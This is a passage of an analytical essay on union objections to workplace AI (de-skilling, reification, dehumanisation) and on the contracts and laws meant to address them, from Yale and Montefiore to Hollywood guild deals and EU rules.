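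The Victorian Trades Hall Council (VTHC), which represents unions in the Australian state of Victoria, has made one of the fullest union arguments about de-skilling. It told an inquiry into digital technology at work that employers simplify jobs in two ways. They can use automation to reduce the kinds of task a worker does, or they can divide one trained worker's duties among several lower-paid people, usually outside the firm, which applies the Babbage principle to outsourcing. VTHC argues that AI "transfers productive knowledge from workers to employer-controlled machines", so that employers can hire almost anyone and pay them less.

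VTHC also claims that de-skilling is one of employers' main reasons for introducing AI. It cites research on German manufacturing in which a manager wanted to shift work to "less qualified and therefore cheaper workers". At one company, called Smart Electrics in the research, managers ordered skilled production workers to record their work in enough detail for "any random person" to do it. "I'm siphoning off his knowledge," one manager said of a worker, adding that he was "replaceable now". Managers seldom admit to this, so the remark is useful evidence of a control motive. But VTHC chose the quotations, and remarks from a couple of managers don't show how common the motive is.

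Britain's Trades Union Congress, a federation of 47 unions with 5.3 million members, is more cautious. Its *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025) mentions a warning that "deskilled workers may be less able to command a good wage", alongside the hope that AI will open up new jobs and remove drudgery. The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, a submission to a parliamentary committee in July 2026, returns to deskilling under the heading "cognitive offloading", which means letting a machine do your thinking. Its main evidence is Shen and Tamkin's experiment on how software developers learn new skills. The experiment doesn't show that a trained developer's job now needs less skill or pays less, which is the TUC's larger worry.

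The TUC cites more relevant evidence on work intensification from a study of an American technology company where employees took up AI voluntarily, hoping to free time for better work. Instead they worked faster, took on tasks from other people's jobs and spread their work over more hours of the day. Because they had chosen to use the tools, a ban on timers and scores would not have helped them. The TUC concludes that employers need to redesign jobs if workers are to share in the gains.

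The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), Canada's largest union, is more concerned with how employers use AI to manage people. Its *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026) asks the Senate for laws that protect workers' "dignity and autonomy", and objects to "bossware", software that lets employers record keystrokes, listen to conversations and track emotions or attention. DC 37, which represents public employees in New York City, connects management by AI with the loss of skill. Its *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026) describes testimony to the state senate about the "deskilling and dehumanization of the workforce", and argues that when machines make the decisions, "worker expertise and discretion is filtered out".

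| Complaint | Demands that follow |
|---|---|
| Employers can hire anyone for work that used to take long training (VTHC) | Employers retrain workers on the job, or pay them until they find an equivalent one |
| Software makes decisions about people that nobody can explain (VTHC) | A ban on using AI to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss |
| Software tracks emotions and builds profiles of workers (CUPE) | A ban on emotion recognition, and a right to appeal to a human |
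| Algorithmic management speeds up work and reduces autonomy (TUC) | Impact assessments, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a legal right to bargain over new technology |

VTHC's demand about de-skilling would not stop an employer from de-skilling a job. If Ruth's insurer made her redundant, it would have to retrain her or support her until she found similar work. It could still keep the drafting program and give the remaining work to somebody with two weeks' training. VTHC also wants employers to consult unions before any major change in technology. Consultation might save the skilled tasks in a job like Ruth's if the employer listened.

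### Reification in plainer words

Unions rarely, if ever, use the word "reification". VTHC writes that employers can treat de-skilled workers as "interchangeable objects". An AFL-CIO email to supporters quotes a speaker who calls a use of technology "dehumanizing" and complains of "dumbing [creativity and craft] down to ones and zeroes". These phrases are closer to dehumanisation than to reification, because they are about being replaceable or losing what is human in the work.

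VTHC comes closer to the philosophers when it complains of a "veil of objectivity". It quotes a worker in British education who tried to question a decision an employer had used AI to make about a colleague. The managers "didn't really understand it themselves", and the worker expected them to reply that "the system cannot lie". Ruth's manager treats her 71 in much the same way.

The demand that best fits this complaint is VTHC's call for employers to tell workers and unions which decisions the software is used for, what data it was trained on, which variables it uses and what objectives it is designed to meet. On Jütten's account of reification, this would help because workers could then argue for different variables and objectives.

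### Yale's "passive automation"

The most detailed recent account of AI taking skilled work out of a job is *Artificial University*, a report published in autumn 2026 by Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union branch that represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. Its parent union, UNITE HERE, is a North American union best known for representing hotel and casino staff. In 2024 Yale committed $150 million to AI and launched Clarity, a platform that gives its staff access to several language models.

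Tamera Sternberger, who works in Yale's fundraising office, used to spend weeks drafting and revising donor appeals with her manager. She told the union that since autumn 2025 her managers have had AI do almost all of this. She now organises student events, which includes carrying equipment to the rooms. She said that writing and editing had been at least half of her job (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*).

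If Sternberger's account is right, AI now does the skilled part of her job and she is left with the routine part, which is the kind of de-skilling Braverman described. It has also shifted decisions from her to her managers, who now tell the software what to write. She is presumably still a good writer, but she gets little practice.

Dana Greene, an administrative assistant in the School of Public Health, reported a smaller change. She used to ask her manager about travel rules, but her manager now encourages her to try Clarity first. The union asks who would be responsible if the AI gave a wrong answer and the university lost money on a booking.

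The union's broader claim is that Yale is shrinking its clerical workforce through "passive automation". By this it means that when people retire or quit, the university uses AI to help cover their work instead of hiring replacements. If an employer has 1,000 clerks, 8% leave each year, and it replaces half of those who leave, the workforce shrinks by 4% a year. After five years 815 clerks remain, and 185 jobs have gone without any layoffs.

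The people who stay can suffer too. One member told a rally in October that she now did the work of three people because Yale had not replaced those who left. She felt constant pressure to use Clarity to cope. Passive automation therefore intensifies work even though every current worker's job is safe, and it keeps beginners from being hired.

There is less evidence that AI caused the fall in numbers. According to Deminne, who writes for a left-wing news site that supports the union, membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025 and then dropped sharply. If the union's figure of 3,933 counts the same people, the union has lost 179 members, or about 4%. Yale could have left posts empty to save money for reasons unrelated to AI. The union also reports that AI has made some work less efficient, which makes it harder to see how AI could replace the people who left. Both claims could be true if AI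 helps with some tasks and hinders others, or if managers cut posts expecting savings that never came. A better test would be to compare how many vacancies Yale filled in departments that use Clarity heavily and in those that hardly use it.

According to Deminne, Yale maintains that using AI is "voluntary". The union disputes this. One worker said that by April 2025 using AI had become a "non-negotiable" part of the job, and the union points to job advertisements that list skill with the university's AI. Even if Yale is right, its reply doesn't address Sternberger's complaint, because she lost her writing when her managers used AI and would have lost it even if she had never opened Clarity herself.

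The union also says Yale broke a 2022 agreement by not giving it 90 days' notice of technology that could substantially alter members' work. It has filed a grievance, which may go to arbitration. Glesby (2026) reported in *Yale labor unions push for AI protections* at the end of October that Yale's approach had alarmed the unions about the future of human labour there.

### Hotel workers who wanted a say in the software

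UNITE HERE's national leadership published its own report in September 2026. The leadership is more optimistic than the union's Yale branch because it thinks workers can change technology that they can't keep out. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* summarises UNITE HERE's approach: negotiate whenever an employer wants to introduce new technology, study how it affects workers, and help developers build better tools. The union won the right to such negotiations in 2018 and has used it more than a hundred times since.

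The clearest example involves hotel housekeepers, who push heavy carts over carpet and have the worst injury record in the industry. They used to work from a paper list and choose which room to clean next. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes an app that replaced the list and gave them one room at a time. The app put important guests' rooms first wherever they were, so housekeepers had to double back along corridors and in lifts. A union researcher said the app "stripped them of a whole set of control and autonomy".

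Taking room planning away from housekeepers was an example of Taylor's separation of planning from doing. It made the planning worse because housekeepers know which rooms are close together. In Las Vegas, housekeepers collected their own data and won back the right to plan their rooms. Delivery drivers at a large technology company got their employer to use a monitoring system for coaching and joint route reviews instead of discipline.

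The union reported these successes itself, the same sympathetic news site retold them, and the employers might describe them differently. Still, the successes suggest that workers can object strongly to how an employer has set up software and accept the software once the setup changes.

### Why unions want different things

*A First Look at Labor's AI Values* (Khan and Feng, 2025) analysed 17 statements on technology by 15 unions and other worker organisations. Feng told Tech Policy Press, in *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI*, that they had found "a lot of cohesion around worker voice". But unions that agree on wanting "voice" may want different things, such as a veto, a seat on a design committee or just a meeting before their employer introduces the software.

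The same union often wants to ban some uses of AI and have workers benefit from others. VTHC would prohibit AI from deciding whom to hire, so it would reject Fritts and Cabrera's suggestion that algorithms could screen applicants. But it says that Victorian unions "are not opposed to technological progress" and wants workers to share in the wealth that progress creates. CUPE wants to outlaw emotion recognition but also wants public money for AI that helps workers do their jobs. Both distinguish roughly between software that employers use on workers and tools that workers use themselves.

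Some campus unions also reject particular tools. United Campus Workers of Arizona's *Official Statement on ASU Atomic* (2026) calls on Arizona State University to abandon an AI course builder "in its entirety". For $5 a month, the product assembles a course within minutes from lecturers' existing materials, which the union says the university used without their knowledge or consent. The lecturers have an interest in stopping it because the university could sell a version of their expertise without paying them to teach. Getting the lecturers' consent and paying them might remove that conflict, but better design would not.

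Other campus workers both reject AI and bargain over it. *University of Chicago UE Members Find AI Conference Valuable* (King, 2026) describes an October conference called "Against the AI Campus". Participants discussed how universities could use AI to "degrade or displace our labor" in teaching, research and advising, and heard from union branches that had negotiated protections.

A union can also demand refusal for reasons that have little to do with the quality of work. In *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir* (2026), the American union National Nurses United demands that hospitals immediately cut ties with Palantir, an AI company whose growth it calls a "dangerous threat to democracy and human rights". Nurses could hold this view even if the company's software never interfered with their clinical judgement, and a say in how the software worked would not satisfy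 them.

Building workers have the strongest reason to support the AI industry. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, reported that construction unions were already benefiting from the boom in data centres while other unions concentrated on protections. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private spending on American non-residential construction, excluding data centres, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July.

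In northern Virginia, this work has given members of an electricians' union far more hours and allowed the union to take on hundreds of apprentices, who are getting the kind of start that Tom may never get in insurance. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. Construction unions have also fought proposals to pause the building of data centres.

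AI harms office workers more than the electricians who help build data centres. In August, an official of the Virginia electricians' union defended data centres in the New York Times. The president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union replied in the Guardian that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Both were representing their members' interests. An electrician can install a data centre's power supply without losing any skill or having an algorithm score the work, while a clerk elsewhere may have to work under the software that runs there.

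The American Federation of Teachers is somewhere between the two. It works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president does not support a national pause on data centres. But its toolkit for members (AFT, 2026) recommends resources on shared decision-making and the "irreplaceability of human expertise" in teaching. Teachers may well benefit from learning to use AI, and the union gains some influence over how they learn. The union also has more reason than the Arizona lecturers to stay on good terms with the companies.

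These divisions make it hard for the AFL-CIO, to which many of these unions belong, to oppose the industry as a whole. According to Mills Rodrigo, the federation's leaders have been reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose AI data centres in their area.

### Are these objections a way to get better pay?

Yale might reasonably suspect that its clerical workers are complaining about AI to strengthen their bargaining position on pay. The union published its report during contract negotiations, about three months before Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022) expires on 17 January 2027. Yale Daily News' *Thousands rally for higher pay in Yale unions’ contract negotiations* (2025) had reported a year earlier that keeping wages in line with inflation was a top priority for the unions. Protesters at that rally carried signs about the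 cost of living that read "We can't keep up", and the same slogan appeared at the October 2026 demonstration.

The timing shows that AI is one issue in a larger dispute, not that Sternberger is pretending to miss writing. Unions also have good reason to raise complaints when a contract is about to expire, because employers have to listen then.

Unions openly link de-skilling to pay. VTHC argues that workers with scarce skills have "outsized leverage" over employers, and the TUC describes workers as people who "sell time and skills in return for wages". Most of that argument would no longer apply if employers guaranteed everyone's job and pay until retirement. Sternberger's complaint would still apply, because she would keep her writer's salary but be carrying equipment instead of writing.

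The settlements a union accepts are better evidence of its priorities than its submissions. The Las Vegas housekeepers won control over the order in which they cleaned rooms, which suggests that they wanted control for its own sake, or at least wanted to walk less. Casino cocktail servers got money after employers brought in automatic drink dispensers. The servers documented the bartending they still had to do, and the union won the largest arbitration awards in its history. The awards also made the machines unprofitable, so the servers may have been using pay as leverage over technology rather than technology as leverage for pay.

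UNITE HERE's former president recalled that technology was the last issue settled in both the Las Vegas talks and the 2018 Marriott strike. If the union had raised it only for leverage, it would probably have conceded sooner. But the issue also covered severance pay and protection for displaced workers, so the union could have held out for those and cared little about autonomy.

Under the text of a 2026 memorandum at Harvard, a union would withdraw its proposed language on AI. In return, Harvard would discuss AI that directly affected working conditions, and bargain over the effects where the law required, "without restricting the University's use of AI in any way". A union that signed this might have other priorities, or it might be too weak to get better terms.

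The best evidence that the objections are sincere comes from workers with no union contract to negotiate. Meta's engineers petitioned against having their work recorded, and insurance adjusters complain in anonymous reviews about tools they are required to use. Some of these workers also fear for their jobs, but anonymous reviewers are unlikely to get higher pay by complaining.

A union's motives affect how far to trust its evidence. If Ruth's union wanted a pay rise, it would have reason to publicise the bereaved policyholder's call and keep quiet about colleagues who like the drafts. But the timer would penalise her for that call whatever the union wanted. The union could find out how much its members mind the timer by asking them in a secret ballot to choose between removing it and a 2% raise. Even then, someone who can barely pay the rent might choose the raise despite hating the timer.

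## Do contracts and laws answer the objections?

Contracts and laws have done more to regulate how employers measure and judge workers than to protect skill. Unions have often won notice of new software, or a promise that a person will make the final decision. They have seldom won rules that keep skilled work in a job, and they seem to have won time to practise without AI even less often.

| Remedy | Objection it can address | What it leaves untouched |
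|---|---|---|
| Notice and consultation | Reification, if workers can change what the software measures | De-skilling, unless the employer gives way |
| Consent and payment | Reification, when an employer wants to copy a person's work or likeness | De-skilling, and people who can't afford to refuse |
| A human makes the final decision | Dehumanisation, if the human can listen and disagree | Reification, if the human simply believes the score |
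| Limits on data collection | Reification, since an employer can't score what it can't record | De-skilling |
| Protected tasks or staffing levels | De-skilling of the job | Timers and scores |
| Training and practice time | Skill loss and failures of skill formation | How the employer measures and treats people |

### Notice and consultation

One of the most ambitious consultation agreements covers about 62,000 workers at Kaiser Permanente, the healthcare company whose telephone nurses complained about call times. Kaiser and an alliance of unions reached it in 2025, after more than 150 hours of talks that Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed and describe in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. A task force of five union and five management members discusses technology that affects more than one of Kaiser's regions. More than 3,500 existing workplace teams are also meant to be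 trained to suggest uses for AI.

The two sides disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to take part from the moment managers decided which problem needed solving. Managers doubted this was feasible, because some plans are confidential and many parts of Kaiser choose technology. The final text provides for employee input into a process that "may include" identifying the problem, which allows both interpretations.

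The task force can make recommendations but has no veto. Kaiser must also "inform the union, per local practice" of any new AI for monitoring productivity or performance. Nurses with such a clause would learn about software that rates their tone of voice, but the clause wouldn't let them refuse it. Kochan and colleagues concede that the agreement gives less attention to guardrails, perhaps because local contracts cover them. They also report that the pay talks for the same contract were the bitterest in the partnership's 29 years, which is a bad sign for an arrangement that depends on goodwill.

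Other consultation rights vary widely. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), describes a contract at South Shore University Hospital that lets nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would let the university use AI "in its sole discretion".

Some unions are still fighting for basic information. Fox News quotes the president of the NewsGuild of New York accusing New York Times managers of "rejecting both transparency and accountability" over how they use AI on staff. She said this during a contract dispute that also covered pay and hybrid work, so the union had reason to put it strongly. But workers can't challenge a measurement they don't know about, so the other remedies are of little use without notice.

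Scandinavian unions learned about fifty years ago that consultation had limits. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how computers would affect its members' jobs. Local technology agreements followed, and in 1975 Norway's main union and employer federations signed a national one. Employers had to explain new computer systems in language a layperson could follow, and workers could choose a representative to deal with those systems. Sweden and Denmark later adopted similar arrangements.

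These agreements gave workers information but few alternatives. A representative could object to a system, but suppliers had designed nearly everything on the market for managers. From 1981 to 1985, Nordic graphic workers' unions and researchers tried to build an alternative in the UTOPIA project. They designed newspaper page-layout software around what skilled typographers did, and tested ideas on mock-ups before anybody wrote the program. The project had a lasting influence on how designers involve users, but it didn't save the typographers' trade. A right to consultation is therefore more useful to workers who have their own technical experts, and more useful still if somebody is willing to build what they ask for.

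### The clause at Montefiore

Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, soon learned how much protection a consultation clause would give them. They were among about 15,000 New York nurses who went on strike on 12 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Montefiore's nurses ratified a new contract with AI protections on 11 February. The last strikers, at NewYork-Presbyterian, settled ten days later, ending a 41-day strike, according to WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026).

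*Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them* (Hughes, 2026) quotes the AI clause in Montefiore's union contract. If "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital must meet the union to "avoid those impacts".

NewYork-Presbyterian's clause is similar, but covers only job losses that AI "directly" causes. In *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, Schreiber (2026) objected that the clause offered discussions but no concrete protection for jobs. He was writing for a socialist website hostile to the union's leaders, but he read the wording fairly.

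Twelve of Montefiore's nurses worked in utilization review, where they read patients' charts and argued that insurers should cover the care. Prism (2026) reports that when they returned from the strike, they had to use a tool from Datavant that shortens the process of sending records to insurers. They assumed it was for clearing the strike backlog, but they had to keep using it after the backlog was gone. On 28 May the hospital wrote to tell them that their jobs would end in 45 days.

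Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and denies replacing the nurses with Datavant. According to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, a spokesperson described the technology as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". One nurse said managers had told staff it wasn't AI, although Datavant calls it an AI platform on its website. Hughes reports that executives now say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. The layoff letter also promised to look for other suitable jobs for the nurses.

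The union filed a grievance (a formal complaint under the contract) because Montefiore had announced the layoffs without holding the meeting. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) describes a further complaint that managers are doing work reserved for union members. The Brief had found no ruling on either complaint by 8 December.

The two complaints partly conflict, because if managers took over some of the nurses' work, it is harder to show that AI caused the job losses. Even if the union wins on the AI clause, the wording entitles it to a meeting, which might delay the layoffs without preventing them.

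The union could have asked for a better clause, one requiring talks whenever software or an outside contractor takes over a nurse's task, whether or not the software counts as AI. American journalists have tried to solve part of this problem. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* reports that more than three dozen newsroom agreements now cover AI, and lists a clear definition of AI among the priorities the best ones address.

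The dispute is also about skill. Ajita Mathew, a nurse for 36 years, told the Bronx Times it was "heartbreaking" to see the department's work "reduced to a click". She had heard that someone would select the necessary records from a chart and send them to the insurer. If only that task remains, the job has lost the part that required a nurse. The hospital could reply that much of the work was always paperwork. One could test this by comparing how often insurers refused complicated cases before and after the change.

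In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Marilyn Shuler, one of the twelve, asked Montefiore to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". That would have protected a skilled task, which a meeting does not. According to The Rupture Brief, the contract does bar Montefiore from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions, but this only helps nurses who are still employed to make those decisions.

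### Consent and payment for writers and actors

Hollywood writers dealt with a related problem by changing what counts as writing under their contract. Under the 2023 terms that Fortune (2023) describes, studios must tell writers if AI produced any of the material they receive. AI can't receive a writing credit, and its output doesn't count as "literary material" or as source material.

These definitions affect pay. Without them, a studio could generate a bad script and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate for a rewrite, much as clients pay translators less to correct a machine's draft. Under the contract, the studio has to treat the writer as the first writer on the project. This removes one financial reason to de-skill the job, but it doesn't guarantee interesting work, since a writer on full pay could still spend weeks repairing a machine's dialogue.

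The writers' 2026 contract keeps these terms and adds little. According to the Writers Guild of America's summary, a company must notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system to create outputs. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but can't block it. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The union had concentrated on its health fund, which should receive at least $321 million in additional contributions. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026).

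Actors face a more literal kind of reification, because a studio can scan an actor and own a digital replica that performs without them. In 2023 their American union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and payment for replicas. Its 2025 contract for commercials requires advertisers to pay for a replica's performance as if the actor had performed in person (DLA Piper, 2025). Using a replica therefore saves an advertiser nothing on the actor's fee, though it may still save on studio time and travel.

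The union's 2026 contract also deals with "synthetic performers", which generative AI creates from scratch, because they are not based on any particular person who could give or refuse consent. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a memorandum stating that producers do not intend to use one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that a producer would have to show this value compared with both a union actor and a replica of one, but that the two sides did not define the phrase.

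According to RedShark News, union leaders expect this test and an arbitration clause to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. Whether that happens depends on what arbitrators accept as value. If a producer can argue that a cheaper performer frees money for a better film, the test will block very few synthetic performers. If only artistic value counts, the test could be a strong protection, because a producer would have to explain why no human could play the part.

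Individual consent is also weak when someone who refuses loses the job. A star can turn down a scan, but an extra who refuses may not work that day. Equity, the British performers' union, asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win AI protections. In December 2025 more than 99% of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of about 75%. The ballot was indicative, so it showed employers members' views but gave nobody legal protection for refusing. Still, if everyone refused together, a producer couldn't solve the problem by replacing one extra.

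Ruth could use a similar clause about her corrections. It would require her insurer to tell her union before using them to train the drafting program, and to discuss payment. She might get some money for teaching the software, but her job would still need less skill.

### Protected tasks and staffing levels

An employer can follow every rule about notice and consent and still take skilled work away from workers. Rules about who does the work address de-skilling more directly, but whoever writes them has to decide what to protect.

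The City University of New York (CUNY) has agreed that the teacher of record for every course "will be in an Instructional Staff title", according to PSC-CUNY, the staff union. The university therefore can't list a chatbot as the teacher. But it could still adopt a course builder like the one that lecturers in Arizona rejected and leave the teacher of record to supervise the result, so the clause protects teaching posts better than teaching skills.

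New York State has gone further for public employees. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a union leaflet, describes a law that took effect on 19 December 2025 for staff of local governments, school districts and public universities. Their employers may not use AI in a way that results in "displacement of employees" or the "transfer of existing duties".

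The wording about duties comes close to banning de-skilling. If the law covered Ruth, she could argue that her insurer had transferred the decision on each claim to a program. The insurer would reply that she still decides, because she approves the drafts. A rule like this also protects tedious duties that workers would happily give up, so unions may want the power to waive it.

Staffing levels are easier to enforce. On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that the AI agreement is meant "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". The union represents about 1,500 nurses, and 99% of those voting had authorised a strike eleven days earlier. The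 agreement is too new to have shown results.

Nurses could prove a breach of its staffing ratio more easily than a breach of its protection for clinical judgement. Suppose the ratio is one nurse for every five patients, so a ward with 20 patients needs four nurses. If the hospital buys software that writes up notes and then sends one nurse home, each of the other three has nearly seven patients, which anyone can check by counting. The ratio therefore protects nurses from work intensification as well as job loss. Clinical judgement can't be counted, and a hospital could leave every decision formally with the nurse while still making it awkward to disagree with the software.

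### Why a human sign-off can be empty

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the European Union the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but people can usually still demand human intervention and contest the result. Britain relaxed its version in a 2025 act, which allows most such decisions if people can get a human to review them.

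Employers can try to get around the word "solely" by having a person click a button, but courts don't always accept this. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, after finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had to go to court to establish that, which most workers will never do.

A person needs time to check a draft before they can disagree with it. Ruth's timer allows four minutes for each draft, or 120 drafts in an eight-hour day. Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes and a glance takes one. She could check 12 drafts properly and glance at the other 108 in 468 of her 480 minutes. If 5% of the drafts contain a serious mistake that only a proper check would reveal, six arrive each day. If she chose which drafts to check properly at random, she would catch 0.6 of those mistakes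 on average. Her experience might help her choose better, but the insurer can say that a human approved all 120 drafts however many mistakes she misses.

Real reviews can be much quicker. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

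The reviewer also needs the authority to disagree. Ruth is allowed to edit any draft, but each edit counts slightly against her on Friday. Some nurses have won more freedom. A nurse at Mission Hospital told Healthcare Brew that staff can opt out of the AI in Epic, their records system, and that the union had to force the hospital to accept guardrails.

A reviewer needs skill and information as well as time and authority. People who have stopped doing the work may lose the ability to spot mistakes, and even experts often follow bad advice from a machine. If a manager must approve the dismissal of everyone scoring below 60 but sees only the scores, she can check that each score is below the cutoff but has no grounds for disagreeing. A human has then approved the dismissal without anyone considering the worker's case.

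The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses several of these weaknesses, but only for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. It wouldn't cover Ruth, who works for an ordinary insurer. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to overrule the software, and must not punish them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

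American protection varies by state. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill restricting employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected that its notice rules would burden businesses that used harmless tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline, and has banned uses that discriminate. The Illinois law helps against bias, but an employer can comply with it and still treat workers as scores.

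A company that wants to know whether its reviews are real could slip drafts with known mistakes into the queue. This would show whether a reviewer who never changes anything is missing mistakes or has software that rarely makes them. The company would need to use the results to judge the process and not the reviewer, or it would be adding another way to score workers.

Human review can also make the reviewer's job worse. The policyholder benefits, at least on paper, from having a person approve the decision, but Ruth, who does the approving, spends her day supplying approvals as one part of the system.

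### Limits on what employers measure

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in Paris that rated nurses' feelings from their tone of voice would probably be breaking the law. But the European Commission's guidelines don't treat written text as biometric data, so the same employer might be able to score nurses' empathy from a transcript. A nurse who minds having her kindness turned into a number would object to both for much the same reason.

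Much of the AI that employers use to recruit, evaluate or monitor people is "high-risk" under the Act. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using it, and must assign competent people with real authority to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on them should check which date applies. A simple timer may not count as AI under the Act.

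The Platform Work Directive restricts data more broadly. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work. The ban on emotional data applies however the platform obtained the data, so a platform could not avoid the ban by analysing a transcript instead of a voice.

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, can deal with monitoring that is legal. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can also call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense, which addresses the main weakness of the early Scandinavian agreements. German employees in Ruth's position could bargain over whether the timer should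 allow four minutes or ten, and whether edits should count as delays. This is probably the best legal answer to reification, because it gives workers some power over how their employer scores them.

It is less useful against de-skilling. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts. The employer couldn't see what they did there, so it wasn't monitoring them. The court was not deciding whether the tool might weaken their skills. A German Ruth would therefore have a strong say over the timer but a much weaker one over the drafts, unless the drafting program also records what she does.

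### Time to learn and practise

Employers and unions readily agree on training, but it usually covers how to use AI. Kaiser's agreement provides for innovation training and for identifying gaps in workers' skills. This may help people keep their jobs as the technology changes, but it won't maintain an endoscopist's ability to spot abnormalities or teach Tom to question a policyholder.

Joe-Ann Fergus of the Massachusetts Nurses Association, a nurses' union, told Prism that the earlier clinicians are exposed to AI, the higher their risk of de-skilling. PASNAP, a union of nurses and other health workers in Pennsylvania, proposes that clinicians not use AI for assessment or diagnosis in their first two years. It argues that newer staff are more likely to follow bad suggestions and need time to learn to make judgements alone.

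This measure is aimed more directly at skill formation than any other here. But it could harm patients if an inexperienced nurse misses something that AI would have caught. A hospital could reduce that risk by having beginners form their own view before they see the AI's, as Sánchez suggests for doctors.

Practice without the program reduces output, which may explain why unions rarely win time for it. If Ruth approves 120 drafts a day but can investigate only eight claims herself, one day a week without the program means she processes 112 fewer claims out of 600, or about 19% of her weekly output. An afternoon a week would reduce it by about 9%. The insurer might make up some of the loss through fewer wrong payments, but it would lose the output immediately, and Ruth could take the skill to a competitor.

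## Are these good reasons to refuse AI at work?

All three objections can give workers good reason to want a change, but that doesn't by itself justify refusing to use the software. Ruth's insurer could respond to her complaint about the timer by scrapping it, letting staff vote on it, changing how it works or paying her more. People who fully agree with her complaint could still disagree about which response is right.

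### What each demand assumes

Set out as arguments, the objections look like this:

- De-skilling: AI takes over the work that needs skill, or leaves people too little practice to gain or keep it. Skill gives workers bargaining power and something to take pride in. Therefore workers have a reason to object.
- Reification: employers judge workers by scores that the workers can't question or change. People should have a say in the standards that others judge them by. Therefore workers have a reason to object.
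- Dehumanisation: employers use AI to treat workers as replaceable parts. Employers owe workers some attention to their circumstances and feelings. Therefore workers have a reason to object.

Each argument starts with a factual claim that may be true in one workplace and false in another. Even where the claim is true, the conclusion is only that something is wrong. Justifying a particular remedy requires a further premise.

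| Demand | What it would mean for Ruth's timer | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the technology | The insurer removes it | Employers can't or won't use it without the harm, and the harm is worse than what customers and other workers would lose without it |
| Give workers a veto | Staff vote on whether to keep it | Workers judge the harm better than managers do, and will consider people who have no vote |
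| Redesign it | It pauses during difficult calls, and edits no longer count as delays | A less harmful version would keep most of the benefit, and somebody has a reason to build and use it |
| Pay compensation | Ruth gets a higher wage for working under it | Money can make up for the harm, and workers know what they are accepting and can afford to say no |

A premise can be true of one of Ruth's programs but not the other. Policyholders managed without the timer, so removing it would probably do them little harm. Removing the drafting program might make a family with a flooded kitchen wait an extra week for its money.

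### The case for refusal

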